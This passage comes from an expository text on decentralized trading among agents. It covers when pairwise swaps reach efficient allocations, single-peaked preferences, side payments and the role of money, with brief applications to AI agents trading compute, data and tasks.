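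Ada or Cleo could take Ben's role instead. For example, Ada could swap the camera for Ben's book, then swap the book for Cleo's lens. But each would rather someone else did it, because the other two get their first choice without taking any risk. If they all wait, no one trades.

Longer circles require more foresight. In Brandt and Wilczynski's market with a hundred agents, one agent could trade its way round the circle and give each of the others its first choice. That takes 99 trades in the right order, and the agent would hold something worse than its original good until the last trade. If each trade had a 99% chance of success, the agent would complete all 99 only about 37% of the time.

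Foresight can also help one agent and hurt another. Beynier and colleagues give an example in which Ada and Ben both rank the lens first, the book second and the camera last, while Cleo ranks the camera first and the lens second. Ada has the book, Ben the camera and Cleo the lens. If nobody plans ahead, Ben and Cleo swap and both get their first choice, while Ada keeps the book. But if Ada meets Ben first, she can offer him the book for the camera, and he accepts because he prefers the book. Ada now has her last choice, but she can swap it for Cleo's lens. Ben is left with the book instead of the lens. Both final allocations are efficient, so Ada's foresight doesn't improve efficiency.

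Beynier and colleagues prove that this sort of manipulation is possible under any procedure that pairs agents without using their preferences and gives every pair at least one chance to swap. A procedure that leaves out some pair isn't always efficient, because those two agents may be the only ones who could gain from trading. So no procedure that ignores preferences when choosing pairs can always reach an efficient allocation and also be *strategy-proof*, meaning that no agent ever gains by accepting a swap it dislikes or refusing one it likes. This holds even when the agents' rankings are of a kind that guarantees an efficient result if everybody is honest. The proof assumes that the manipulator knows everybody else's rankings, which real agents seldom do.

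Lü concludes that the Coase theorem holds only if market participants have enough "entrepreneurial zeal or intellectual foresight" to notice and exploit inefficiencies. This is a strong assumption when an agent has to know other agents' preferences, bear the risk alone and go first while the others wait.

### How much do agents lose by getting stuck?

Damamme, Beynier and colleagues (2015), in *The Power of Swap Deals in Distributed Resource Allocation*, used simulations to measure how often swaps between pairs lead to an efficient allocation. Their markets had equal numbers of agents and goods, and each agent always owned exactly one good. The program picked pairs of agents at random and let them swap if both gained, until no such swap remained. When the agents' rankings were random, about 75% of markets with 10 agents reached an efficient allocation, compared with about 50% of those with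 14 agents and almost none with 30 or more.

Larger markets do worse because the number of possible group exchanges grows much faster than the number of pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs and have 240 possible three-way exchanges, while thirty agents form 435 pairs and have 8,120. There are even more exchanges among four or more agents. An allocation is inefficient if even one group exchange would benefit everyone in it.

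An inefficient allocation might still be nearly as good as an efficient one. To measure the difference, Damamme and colleagues gave each agent $n$ points for owning its first choice out of $n$ goods, $n-1$ points for its second choice and so on, down to 1 point for its last. This scoring assumes cardinal utilities that can be compared between agents, which rankings alone don't provide.

With these points, getting stuck can never cost the agents more than half of the best possible total. An agent's score is 1 plus the number of goods that it ranks below its own. If no pair wants to swap, then in every pair at least one agent ranks the other's good below its own. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the total score is at least

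$$n+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

The total is at most $n^2$, which is less than twice this minimum. Lü's example is the worst case for three agents, since they are stuck with a total of 6 when they could have 9. Damamme and colleagues construct similar examples for any odd number of agents. In a market of 101, everybody can be stuck with their 51st choice even though they could all have their first.

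Group deals do not improve the worst case when outcomes are compared with the highest total that any allocation could achieve. Agents may start at an efficient allocation with only about half of that total. Any move to a higher total would then hurt at least one agent, so a procedure that protects agents from losses must leave the allocation unchanged.

The average results were much better than the worst case. With random rankings, swaps reached an average of more than 90% of the highest possible total, compared with about half for a random starting allocation. Allowing exchanges among three agents added only about one percentage point in markets of 10 or more. So the large markets in the simulation almost always stopped at an inefficient allocation, but usually a fairly good one.

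Damamme and colleagues also used real people's rankings of seven kinds of sushi and nine T-shirts. These markets reached efficient allocations more often than markets with random rankings, but swaps achieved only about 82% of the highest possible total for sushi and 92% for T-shirts. Under the rule that nobody may end up worse off, the best possible totals were 87% and 97%, so swaps fell about 5 percentage points short of that limit in both cases. The rule accounted for most of the loss for sushi. People's tastes tend to be similar, so the owners of popular items have little reason to trade.

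One agent can do badly even when the total is good. In the worst case, an agent ends up with its second-to-last choice when every agent could have had its first. But in the simulations with random rankings, even the worst-off agent got something in the top third of its ranking on average, much better than under a standard centralised procedure.

The order in which agents meet affects how well the worst-off agent does. Beynier and colleagues simulated markets of up to 60 agents and compared several ways of choosing the next pair. They used rankings for which swaps always end in an efficient allocation, so the methods differed only in which efficient allocation the agents reached. In theory, the best order can achieve almost twice the total score of the worst. In the simulations, every method averaged more than 90% of the maximum total. But in one type of market, giving priority to the worst-off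 agents brought the lowest score close to the best possible, while the other methods reached only about half of it. Giving priority to the worst-off agents requires somebody to know how highly each agent ranks what it currently has.

Finding the best order is much harder than following a simple rule like this one. A planner who can move goods freely can quickly find the allocation with the highest total, even when nobody is allowed to end up worse off. But Damamme and colleagues prove that determining whether mutually beneficial swaps can reach a given total is NP-complete, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. Their proof constructs a market in which agents pass one good from one to the next. The good's path corresponds to a route through a network, and the agents reach the target total only if the route visits every point exactly once. Deciding whether a network has such a route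 is known to be hard.

Brandt and Wilczynski later proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether some sequence of mutually beneficial swaps ends in an efficient allocation. According to Huang and Xiao, it is also NP-hard to determine whether an agent can ever get a particular good through such swaps when all agents can trade with each other. An agent that knew all the others' rankings might therefore still be unable to work out which trades to make.

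## For which preferences and holdings are trades between pairs enough?

Agents do not have to plan their trades if every allocation at which pairs stop trading is efficient. Whether this is so depends on the agents' holdings and preferences. Between 1968 and 1982, economists worked out the main conditions for divisible goods. Computer scientists later found a condition for markets in which each agent owns one indivisible good.

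### Where trade in divisible goods leads

In the earlier rice and beans example, Ada and Ben kept halving the size of their swaps, so they traded forever but approached an equal split. Endless trade can also approach an inefficient allocation. If their first swap is half a kilo for half a kilo instead of 1.5 for 1.5, and they again keep halving, Ada approaches 7 kilos of rice and 3 of beans. Each of them ranks bundles by multiplying the kilos of rice by the kilos of beans. That product rises with every swap but never passes 21 for either of them, although an equal split would give each of them 25.

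Feldman (1973), in *Bilateral trading processes, pairwise optimality, and Pareto optimality*, studied a process that avoids this problem. Agents meet in pairs, and each deal has to be a *core* outcome for the two of them, meaning that neither ends up worse off than before and no other division of their combined goods would be better for both. Ada and Ben would therefore finish trading in one meeting. In a larger market, a trade with one partner can create a reason to trade with another, so pairs keep meeting, and the allocation approaches pairwise efficiency.

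Flåm (2013), in *Reaching Market Equilibrium Merely by Bilateral Barters*, doubts that real agents could carry out such deals, because they are seldom expert negotiators and would have to reveal their preferences to each other in full to find an exact core outcome.

In *Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics with Decentralized Exchange*, Ghosal and Porter (2010) prove that the allocation also approaches pairwise efficiency with probability 1 under much cruder bargaining. In each period, two randomly chosen agents meet. One proposes a random exchange that it would gain from, and the other accepts unless the exchange would make it worse off. The proposer needs to know what its partner holds, but not what its partner prefers.

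In their proof, each agent's utility approaches a limit because it never falls and cannot exceed what the agent would get from owning everything. Suppose the agents were approaching an allocation that was not pairwise efficient. Some pair could then make an exchange that left them better off, and any exchange close enough to it would do the same. Random offers would eventually include one of these exchanges, and the trade would push somebody's utility past its supposed limit.

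This works only if the chance of a useful offer does not fall too quickly. Suppose one agent makes all the offers, and the chance of an acceptable one is at most 1/4 in the first period, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. These chances add up to at most one half, so the agents never trade at least half the time.

Agents can, however, make any trades at first, even bad ones, and still approach pairwise efficiency once they start accepting only improvements. In Ghosal and Porter's simulations, agents with preferences like Ada's and Ben's approached it exponentially fast.

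### A gain that no pair can reach

An allocation can be pairwise efficient without being efficient, even when agents can divide goods as finely as they like. Goldman and Starr show this with three traders and three goods, which the table below presents as foods. Each trader's utility is the total value it places on the kilos it holds.

| | Holds | Value of a kilo of rice | Value of a kilo of beans | Value of a kilo of lentils |
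| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 1 kilo of rice, 1 of beans | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 kilo of beans, 1 of lentils | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 kilo of rice, 1 of lentils | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Everybody has a utility of 3. Ada wants more rice, which only Cleo could give her, but Ada could offer only beans, which are worthless to Cleo. Ben wants Ada's beans but could offer only lentils, which Ada does not want. Cleo wants Ben's lentils but could offer only rice, which Ben does not want. No pair can improve on what it has.

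If Ada gives her beans to Ben, Ben gives his lentils to Cleo and Cleo gives her rice to Ada, each trader gives up a kilo worth 1 and receives a kilo worth 2. Everybody's utility rises from 3 to 4. Passing on a smaller amount $e$ would raise it to $3+e$, so the deadlock does not depend on indivisible goods like the camera, the lens and the book in the earlier example.

As Goldman and Starr point out, the example depends on each trader holding none of some good, not on any good being worthless to a trader. If each trader valued its least favourite good at 0.1 a kilo instead of 0, Cleo would want 10 kilos of beans for a kilo of rice and Ada would give at most 2, so they still would not trade.

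### Why holdings matter

Ada would be equally well off if she exchanged a kilo of rice for 2 kilos of beans, so her *exchange rate* between the two goods (the marginal rate of substitution) is 2 kilos of beans per kilo of rice. As in the Edgeworth box, two traders who hold the same two goods can both gain from a small trade if their rates differ, so their rates must be equal once pairs have stopped trading.

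In the example, no two traders hold the same two goods, so nothing makes their exchange rates consistent. For Ada, a kilo of rice is worth 2 kilos of beans. For Ben, 2 kilos of beans are worth 4 of lentils. For Cleo, 4 kilos of lentils are worth 8 of rice. The three-way exchange can benefit all three traders because these rates are inconsistent.

An allocation is efficient if the agents' rates fit a single list of prices. An agent's rates fit if those between the goods it holds match the prices, and if it would not pay more than the price for a good it lacks. Any bundle the agent prefers to its own then costs more, and any bundle it likes equally costs at least as much. A reallocation that helped some agent and hurt none would therefore raise the total cost of the bundles, which is impossible because the goods and their prices stay the same.

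This argument assumes that a good does not become more valuable to an agent, relative to other goods, as the agent gets more of it. Pairwise trade is then enough whenever the agents' holdings overlap so much that a common price list must exist.

### A trader who holds everything

Goldman and Starr credit Trout Rader (1968) with the first condition under which trades between pairs are enough. If pairs have stopped trading and one trader holds some of every good, the allocation is efficient, because that trader's exchange rates can serve as prices for everyone. Anyone else who holds two of the goods must have the same exchange rate between them as this trader, or they would trade with each other. Nobody can be willing to give up more than this trader's rate for a good they lack, or they would trade for it with this trader.

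Suppose Dana joins the market with a kilo of each food and values every kilo at 1. She offers 0.9 kilos of any food for a kilo of any other. Ada gives her a kilo of beans for 0.9 of rice, Ben a kilo of lentils for 0.9 of beans, and Cleo a kilo of rice for 0.9 of lentils. Ada, Ben and Cleo now each have a utility of 3.8 instead of 3, and Dana has 1.1 kilos of each food. With a smaller stock, she could do the same in more rounds.

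Rader's condition concerns what traders hold when trading stops, so the guarantee would not apply if Dana had sold her last lentils by then. Ghosal and Porter give a condition on what traders hold at the start. Suppose every agent prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one, as Ada does when she ranks bundles by the product of the amounts. Then random trade leads to an efficient allocation if one agent starts with some of every good and each of the others starts with at least one good.

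### A good that everybody holds

Feldman found that the allocation is also efficient if, when pairs stop trading, every trader still holds some of one good that they all value.

Suppose Dana stays away, but Ada, Ben and Cleo each have 2 kilos of salt, which all three value at 1 a kilo. Ada buys Cleo's rice for 1.5 kilos of salt, Cleo buys Ben's lentils for 1.5, and Ben buys Ada's beans for 1.5. Each gains 0.5 as a buyer and 0.5 as a seller. They each end up with the same amount of salt as before and 2 kilos of their favourite food.

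Trades between pairs are enough here because salt gives every good a price. Any two people who hold rice when trading stops also hold salt, so they must have the same exchange rate between rice and salt. That rate is the price of rice in salt, and every other good gets a price in the same way. Anyone without rice would give at most this much salt for it, since otherwise they would already have bought some. Salt acts as a kind of money, although the traders also want it for its own sake.

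Goldman and Starr prove that Rader's and Feldman's conditions are two forms of one result. In a table of holdings with a row for each trader and a column for each good, Rader's condition requires a row without zeros, and Feldman's requires a column without zeros. If pairwise efficiency guarantees efficiency for some table, whatever the traders' preferences, it also does so for the table with rows and columns swapped.

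### Letting larger groups trade

If groups of up to $t$ traders can make deals, the conditions become weaker. It is then enough that one trader lacks at most $t-2$ of the goods, or that there is a good that at most $t-2$ traders lack. For pairs, $t-2$ is zero, which gives Rader's and Feldman's conditions again. If three traders can make a deal, the first condition still holds when Dana lacks one of the foods.

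Trading groups never need more members than there are goods. An improving exchange always contains a circle in which each trader passes one good to the next. If the circle has more traders than there are goods, two of them must be passing on the same good, say rice. They can swap recipients, which splits the circle into two smaller ones. The amounts of rice may differ, but at least one of the smaller circles has enough rice and still benefits its members. This splitting can be repeated until no good appears twice.

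So if a thousand traders deal in four goods, no improvement requires more than four of them at once. The limit does not help in Brandt and Wilczynski's market because every item there is a different good, and a hundred agents could gain only from an exchange among all of them.

Goldman and Starr did not find a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. One necessary condition is, roughly, that after removing any one trader, the others' holdings still connect the removed trader's goods. The example fails this condition because only Ada holds both rice and beans, and the only other connection between them runs through lentils, which she lacks. If there were two Adas, two Bens and two Cleos, the market would meet the condition, since removing one Ada would leave another who holds both goods. But pairs still couldn't improve their holdings by trading, because each trader's double has the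 same goods and preferences.

### One good each: single-peaked preferences

When each agent owns a single, unique good, holdings cannot overlap, so any guarantee that trades between pairs are enough has to come from preferences. Agents have *single-peaked* preferences if the goods can be arranged along a single line, shared by all agents, so that each agent likes goods less the further they lie from its favourite in either direction. Agents can have different favourites.

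Suppose the goods are slots on a shared computer at 9, 10 and 11 o'clock. An agent whose favourite is 9 must rank 10 second and 11 last. An agent whose favourite is 10 can rank the other two in either order. Single-peakedness rules out only the two rankings that put 10 last. It is much more restrictive when there are many goods. With $n$ goods, $2^{n-1}$ rankings are single-peaked on a given line. For ten goods, that is 512 of about 3.6 million rankings.

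Beynier and colleagues prove that swaps between pairs always end in an efficient allocation if preferences are single-peaked. The proof uses the fact that, of any three goods, nobody ranks the middle one last.

Suppose no pair wants to swap, but some larger circle of agents could gain if each passed its good to the next. Take the smallest such circle. Each agent in it prefers its own good to all the others in the circle except the one it would receive, because otherwise a shortcut would give a smaller circle. Now pick any agent in the circle and let $g$ be the good in the circle that it likes least. Let Ben be the owner of $g$, Ada the agent whose good he would receive, and Cleo the agent who would receive $g$. Ben likes Cleo's good least of the three agents' goods, Cleo likes Ada's least, and the agent picked at the start likes $g$ least. So each of the three goods is somebody's last choice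 among them, which is impossible if preferences are single-peaked.

In the earlier deadlock over the camera, the lens and the book, each good was some agent's last choice, so no ordering of the goods along a line makes all three rankings single-peaked.

Single-peaked preferences also let agents break some long exchanges into two-way swaps without anyone taking a temporary loss. Suppose Ada has the 9 o'clock slot and would rather have 10, Ben has 10 and would rather have 11, and Cleo has 11 and likes 9 best. A three-way exchange would help all of them. Cleo can get the same result by swapping with Ben, which gives her 10, and then with Ada, which gives her 9. She gains both times because each swap brings her closer to her favourite.

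### How far the guarantee extends

Take all the rankings that are single-peaked on some line and add one that is not. Beynier and colleagues prove that there is then always a market, with rankings drawn from the enlarged set, in which swaps get stuck at an inefficient allocation. With the three slots, it is enough to add one agent who skips the middle:

| | Holds | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
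| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Ben | 9 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Cleo | 11 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

Only Ben's ranking is not single-peaked. Nobody can make a mutually beneficial swap, but a three-way exchange would give everybody their first choice.

Swaps can also be enough when preferences are not single-peaked. Beynier and colleagues give an example in which Ada ranks the slots 9, 10, 11, Ben ranks them 9, 11, 10, and Cleo ranks them 11, 10, 9. Each slot is somebody's last choice, so no ordering of the slots along a line makes these rankings single-peaked. Yet swaps end in an efficient allocation from all six possible starting points.

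Trades between pairs are enough here because Ada and Ben have the same favourite. Three agents can get stuck at an inefficient allocation only if each owns its second choice and their favourites are all different. Only 12 of the 216 ways to assign rankings of three goods to three agents allow this, but swaps got stuck far more often in the larger markets that Damamme and colleagues simulated.

It is not clear how common single-peaked preferences are. Beynier and colleagues cite work suggesting that when people interact, their preferences move towards this form, but also evidence that political preferences on polarising topics can have two peaks.

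### Compute, data and tasks

Of the things AI agents might trade, computing time comes closest to meeting the conditions for divisible goods. Agents can split it finely, and nearly all of them need some. But Goldman and Starr observe that most people do not consume most goods, especially if goods that differ in date, location or quality count as different goods. An hour on a fast chip tonight is then a different good from an hour on a slow chip next week, and few agents will hold both. Credits that an agent can spend on any chip at any time are a better candidate for the good that everybody holds.

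A cloud provider with some of every kind of capacity could play Dana's part, but it would have to avoid selling out and accept every trade that benefited it instead of holding out for a higher price.

A more serious difficulty is that computing jobs often need a minimum amount of hardware. Suppose Ada has 4 chips, on which she runs a job worth 5 credits to her, and with 8 chips she could run one worth 15. Ben and Cleo have 2 chips each, and each chip is worth 1 credit to its owner. All three have plenty of credits. Ada will not buy only Ben's chips or only Cleo's, because 6 chips are no more useful to her than 4. If she could buy all 4 at once, paying Ben and Cleo 3 credits each, she would gain 4 credits and they would gain 1 each. Pairwise trade gets stuck even though everyone has credits, because extra chips become more valuable to Ada once she has enough of them.

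Preferences over time slots may well be single-peaked if each agent has an ideal time and likes slots less the further they are from it. However, an agent that could run its job before or after a daily data update, but not during it, has two peaks. If slots also differ in chip type, a single line may not be enough to represent them. The theorem also covers only agents that own one slot each, whereas many jobs need several. If some slots have no owner, agents may stop swapping while one of them still prefers an unowned slot to its own.

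Data fits the conditions poorly. Datasets are specialised, so two agents will seldom hold the same ones, and the table of holdings will be full of zeros. Datasets also differ in subject, quality and age, which makes a single line unlikely. The theorems assume that a trader gives up what it hands over, but a data seller can keep a copy, so the theorems apply more naturally to exclusive licences.

Tasks are usually indivisible, and an agent may prefer to have fewer of them. If tasks differ mainly in difficulty and each agent has one task, single-peaked preferences are plausible, since an agent may like tasks less the further they are above or below its ability. Such preferences are less likely if the tasks require different skills. An agent that is good at both translation and debugging may prefer either kind of task to the tasks between them, in any ordering that makes the other agents' preferences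 single-peaked.

An overseer can check Rader's and Feldman's conditions from ownership records alone because holdings, unlike preferences, are directly observable, as Goldman and Starr note. To check whether preferences are single-peaked, the overseer needs the agents' rankings, which the agents may have reasons to keep private.

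## Do money and side payments solve the problem?

Ada, Ben and Cleo escaped their deadlock over rice, beans and lentils by using salt, which all three held and valued. Most real markets use money in the same way. A *side payment* is money that one agent gives another as part of a deal that would otherwise leave the recipient worse off. Side payments let pairs escape many but not all deadlocks, depending on how the agents value combinations of goods and how much money they have.

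### From rankings to amounts

An agent deciding whether \$5 is enough for its lens needs more than a ranking. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, set out the usual assumption, the quasi-linear utility introduced earlier. Let $v_i(B)$ be the value in dollars that agent $i$ attaches to bundle $B$. The agent would then pay at most $v_i(B')-v_i(B)$ to exchange $B$ for $B'$. If Ada values a camera at \$2 and a lens at \$3, she would pay up to \$1 to swap the camera for the lens. *Fair Division with Money and Prices* (2022) describes $v_i$ as a personal "price" that the agent attaches to each bundle.

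Because these values are all in dollars, we can add them across agents. Total welfare is now the sum of the values that owners place on their goods, since payments only move money between agents. Kaneko and Wooders point out that adding these values does not involve comparing how happy the agents are. For example, a rich collector may value a camera at more dollars than a poor photographer who needs it for work.

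Money makes efficiency a stricter requirement. When Ada and Ben had only rankings of the camera and the lens, three of the four allocations were efficient. Read the numbers in set I of that example as dollars, and let Ada hold the camera and Ben the lens. The lens is worth \$2 to Ben, but it would raise the value of Ada's holdings from \$2 to \$20. She can buy it for \$5, and both gain. Kaneko and Wooders prove that when agents can pay each other, an allocation is efficient exactly when its total value is the highest possible. If a higher total is available, the agents can move to it and divide the increase so that everybody gains. If not, any change that helps one agent must make another worse off, because payments add up to zero.

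### When can a payment make a deal work?

Endriss and colleagues prove a lemma that answers this for any deal, whatever the number of participants. Suppose a deal changes the allocation from $A$ to $A'$, and participant $i$ pays $p(i)$, which is negative if $i$ receives money. The payments must add up to zero. Participant $i$ gains if

$$v_i(A')-v_i(A) > p(i).$$

The lemma is that *payments can make every participant better off exactly when the deal raises total welfare.*

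One direction follows from adding up the inequalities for all the participants. The left-hand sides add up to the change in total welfare and the right-hand sides to zero, so total welfare must rise. For the other direction, let $G>0$ be the rise in total welfare and $k$ the number of participants. Charge each participant its own gain minus an equal share of the total:

$$p(i)=v_i(A')-v_i(A)-\frac{G}{k}.$$

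A participant who takes a loss has a negative $p(i)$ and receives compensation. The payments sum to $G-G=0$, and everybody ends up better off by $G/k$.

For example, if Ada owns a camera that is worth \$4 to her and \$7 to Ben, a sale raises total welfare by \$3. Splitting that gain equally gives each of them \$1.50, so Ben pays \$5.50. Any other price between \$4 and \$7 would also leave both better off. If the camera were worth only \$3 to Ben, no price would benefit them both.

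By the lemma, two agents can make a mutually beneficial trade if and only if some division of their goods has a higher joint value than the current one.

It also shows that trading with money eventually stops. Counting steps up the agents' rankings no longer limits the number of trades, because an agent could hold any of infinitely many amounts of money. But every deal raises total welfare, so no allocation of goods recurs, and the other earlier limit of $n^m-1$ trades still applies.

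### Selling one item at a time

Values are *additive* if a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. For example, a lens is worth the same to Ada whether or not she has a camera. Endriss and colleagues prove that if all agents have additive values, any sequence of mutually beneficial single-item sales leads to the highest total welfare, so the agents do not need to plan.

With additive values, total welfare is the sum of what each good is worth to its owner. If another allocation has a higher total, it must give at least one good to an agent who values it more than its present owner does. The present owner could sell the good to that agent at a price between their two values, and both would gain. So trading continues until total welfare reaches its maximum.

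Each sale moves a good to an agent who values it more, so a good changes hands at most $n-1$ times and there are at most $m(n-1)$ sales. Five agents with twenty goods make at most 80 sales, whereas the earlier limit for arbitrary rankings was in the millions. Every good ends up with the agent who values it most, wherever it started, so barring ties, the strong Coase theorem holds for the goods, though not for the money.

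Selling items one at a time can fail when their values are not additive. Suppose Ada owns a camera and a lens. To her, the pair is worth \$7, the camera alone \$3, and the lens alone \$2. To Ben, the pair is worth \$8 and either item alone \$3. Selling the lens would cost Ada \$4 and selling the camera would cost her \$5, but Ben would gain only \$3 from either. If he bought both for \$7.50, each of them would gain 50 cents.

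In this case two agents can solve the problem by trading a larger bundle. They cannot if the items belong to different people, as with the chips that Ada needed from Ben and Cleo in the earlier example. Endriss and colleagues cite a proof that the guarantee for single sales cannot be extended. If agents may have any additive values and also values of some other kind, single sales get stuck in some markets. (The only exception is trivial, since agents may also attach a value to owning nothing.)

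Agents can sometimes reach the highest total value without money. If values are additive and each item is worth either \$1 or nothing to each agent, they only need to be willing to give items they don't value to agents who do.

### One deadlock, two outcomes

Now take the three agents who each own their second choice, and put dollar values on the goods.

| | Owns | Value of lens | Value of camera | Value of book |
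| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | camera | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | book | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cleo | lens | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The total is \$6, and it would be \$9 if everybody had their favourite.

**Additive values.** Ada buys the lens from Cleo for \$2.50, Cleo buys the book from Ben for \$2.50, and Ben buys the camera from Ada for \$2.50. The buyer and seller each gain 50 cents from every sale. Everybody ends up with their favourite item, and the payments cancel because each agent pays and receives \$2.50. Nobody has to take a temporary loss like the one Ben took to break the deadlock by barter.

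**Only one item is useful.** Suppose instead that each agent can use only one item, so a bundle is worth as much as the best item in it. If Ada buys the lens and keeps her camera, she gains \$1, but Cleo loses \$2, so they cannot agree on a price. The same is true of the other two sales. That leaves swaps:

- If Ada and Ben swap the camera and the book, Ada loses \$1 and Ben gains \$1.
- If Ben and Cleo swap the book and the lens, Ben loses \$1 and Cleo gains \$1.
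- If Cleo and Ada swap the lens and the camera, Cleo loses \$1 and Ada gains \$1.

Every swap has a joint gain of zero, so by the lemma no payment can make both agents better off. The agents stay at \$6, however much money they have.

Side payments can break the deadlock when each initial swap has a joint gain of zero. Ben could pay Ada exactly \$1 for the swap, leaving both as well off as before, and Ada could then swap the book for Cleo's lens for a joint gain of \$3. This no longer works if each agent values its second choice at \$2.10, because every initial swap then causes a joint loss of 20 cents, even though a three-way exchange would still make each agent 90 cents better off.

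The agents' rankings alone don't determine whether money will break a deadlock, even if they are the full rankings of bundles that Lü gives his agents. If goods are worth \$13, \$12 and \$11 and values are additive, the three sales go through at \$12.50. If single goods are worth \$3, \$2 and \$1, two goods between \$3.10 and \$3.30, and all three \$3.40, the rankings are the same but the agents are stuck.

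*Random Serial Dictatorship with Transfers* (Sundar, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example based on student housing at Stanford. Each student needs one room. Students choose rooms one at a time in a random order, and afterwards pairs may swap rooms and pay each other.

| | Room after choosing | Value of room 1 | Value of room 2 | Value of room 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student A | 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
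| Student B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Student C | 2 | −10 | 0 | 5 |

The total is 10. A swap between A and B, or between A and C, would lower their joint value by 5, and a swap between B and C would lower it by 6, so no pair can agree to swap. But if A took room 1, B room 2 and C room 3, the total would be 14. B and C could each pay A \$3, which more than covers A's loss of 5, and all three would gain. The pairwise swaps lose so much that small changes in the values would not make any of them worthwhile.

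### Money and the double coincidence of wants

The classic account of money suggests a way out of these deadlocks. The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1875 that a double coincidence of wants, where each of two people has what the other wants, seldom occurs. With money, an owner can sell to one person and buy from another.

Starr (1972), in *The Structure of Exchange in Barter and Monetary Economies*, turned this idea into a theorem. He takes the prices of all goods as given and asks whether a set of exchanges can meet three conditions:

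- In every exchange, each side hands over goods of equal value.
- Nobody receives a good they do not want or gives up one they want to keep.
- Everybody ends up with what they want at those prices.

Barter can always meet any two of these conditions, but usually not all three. Suppose three traders in a circle each want the next one's good, and all the goods have the same price. Each could give their good to the person who wants it, but would get nothing back from that person. They could pass everything through one trader, who would have to accept goods he does not want. Or they could refuse to trade, and nobody would get what they want. Starr proves that money, which people accept without wanting it for itself, makes it possible to meet all three conditions.

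As Starr admits, this raises the question of why only one good should have this role, since barter would also work if traders accepted any good in order to pass it on. Ostroy and Starr (1974), in *Money and the Decentralization of Exchange*, answer that barter would require too much information. In their example, a scholar pays for a \$15 hotel room with a copy of his textbook, which the hotelkeeper trades for soap. The soap distributor uses the book to pay a detergent manufacturer, who gives it to a stockholder as a dividend. The stockholder sends it to his son at university, who trades it to a student whose course uses it. The hotelkeeper would accept the book only if he knew that his supplier's supplier would take it. With money, he needs to know only that other people accept it.

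Ostroy and Starr prove a precise version of this. In their model, every pair of traders meets exactly once, everybody knows the prices, and each exchange must be of equal value. A planner who knows what everybody wants can always arrange barter so that all the traders get what they want. But no rule that uses only what the two traders in a meeting know, including their own past trades, can do so in every market. Money removes the need for a planner if each trader starts with enough to pay for everything they intend to buy. When two traders meet, each hands over whatever goods the other wants, and they settle the difference in money. Barter can also succeed without a planner if traders can meet many times, so money saves time as well as information.

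Known prices also break the deadlock among agents who can use only one item. Suppose everybody knows that each good sells for \$2.50. Ada buys the lens from Cleo. It is worth only \$1 more to her than the camera, so she is temporarily \$1.50 worse off. She can accept this loss because she knows what the camera will sell for, even if she doesn't know who wants it. She then sells the camera to Ben and ends up \$1 better off. Ben sells his book to Cleo, and everybody has their favourite.

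Her purchase is not a bilateral trade in the sense used so far, because it leaves her worse off until she sells the camera. *A Theorem on Decentralized Exchange* (Madden, 1976) follows Jevons in defining monetary exchange as any trade that lowers a participant's utility. By that definition, Ben was already making a monetary exchange when he took a temporary loss to break the deadlock by barter. Taking something only to pass it on is much less risky if it is money or has a known price than if it has to go to one particular person.

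The students could escape their deadlock in the same way. If room 1 were free, room 2 cost \$2 and room 3 cost \$6, student A would prefer room 1, B room 2 and C room 3. Each could sell their present room and buy the one they prefer, and the total would be 14. Sundar and colleagues prove that the result is efficient whenever prices match every room with a student in this way. They acknowledge that their model does not explain how students would find the prices. Ostroy and Starr likewise assume that an auctioneer has announced the prices.

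Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026), in *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, note that suitable prices exist when each agent can use at most one object. When agents want several, such prices may not exist, so even an auctioneer might be unable to set them.

### Lü's \$20 bill

Lü argues that money does not solve the problem of pairwise trade. He replaces Ben's book in his three-agent deadlock with a \$20 bill and leaves the rankings unchanged. Ben would like to buy Ada's camera, but Ada prefers the camera to \$20. Cleo would sell Ben the lens for \$20, but Ben prefers to keep the money. Ada would like Cleo's lens, but Cleo does not want the camera. Nobody trades, although all three would be better off if Ada had the lens, Ben the camera and Cleo the money. Lü concludes that a market with money still needs a "double coincidence of value".

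The bill in this example is like a book, because nobody can divide it, only Ben has one, and he cannot add to it. Side payments work under different conditions. Kaneko and Wooders assume that money is perfectly divisible and that everybody has enough that they never run out. Ostroy and Starr's theorem requires every trader to hold enough money to pay for their planned purchases.

The deadlock can disappear when Ben has slightly more money. Suppose Ada values the lens at \$30 and the camera at \$25, Ben values the camera at \$28 and the lens at \$10, and Cleo values the lens at \$15 and the camera at \$10. These values fit Lü's rankings. If Ben has \$26, he can buy the camera from Ada, and she can then buy the lens from Cleo for \$20. Both trades benefit the buyer and the seller.

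Lü is still right that money does not always help, since the students get stuck even with unlimited cash. But their problem is that each can use only one room, while Ben's problem in the \$20 example is that he does not have enough money.

Lü also argues that money adds nothing, because agents who can compare every good with money can compare the goods directly. This is true of comparisons, but money also lets agents divide a gain. If a camera is worth \$3 more to Ben than to Ada, they can split the \$3 in any proportion, which they could seldom do by barter.

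His remaining objection is that there may be some good an agent would not sell for any amount of money. Economists often rule this out by assuming that, for any object an agent might have, some amount of money makes up for losing it. Kazumura and colleagues call this assumption "possibility of compensation."

An agent that would not sell its good at any price does not always prevent efficiency. If Ada would not give up her camera for anything, leaving it with her is efficient. The difficult case is an agent that would exchange its good for another good but not for money. For example, Ada might always need some photographic equipment, so she would swap the camera for the lens but never sell it and be left with nothing. If Ben and Cleo felt the same way about their goods, money would not help and the original deadlock would remain. However, Ada would probably have a price if she could buy another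 camera in a shop.

Lü replies that if every bundle does have a price, the value of money becomes circular, because people want money only for the goods it can buy. Kaneko and Wooders avoid this circularity by treating money as purchasing power over goods outside the model. A model of a market in cameras and lenses, for example, can take the value of a dollar as given because dollars also buy other things. Lü's objection would be stronger against agents that paid each other in tokens they could not spend anywhere else.

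### Running out of money

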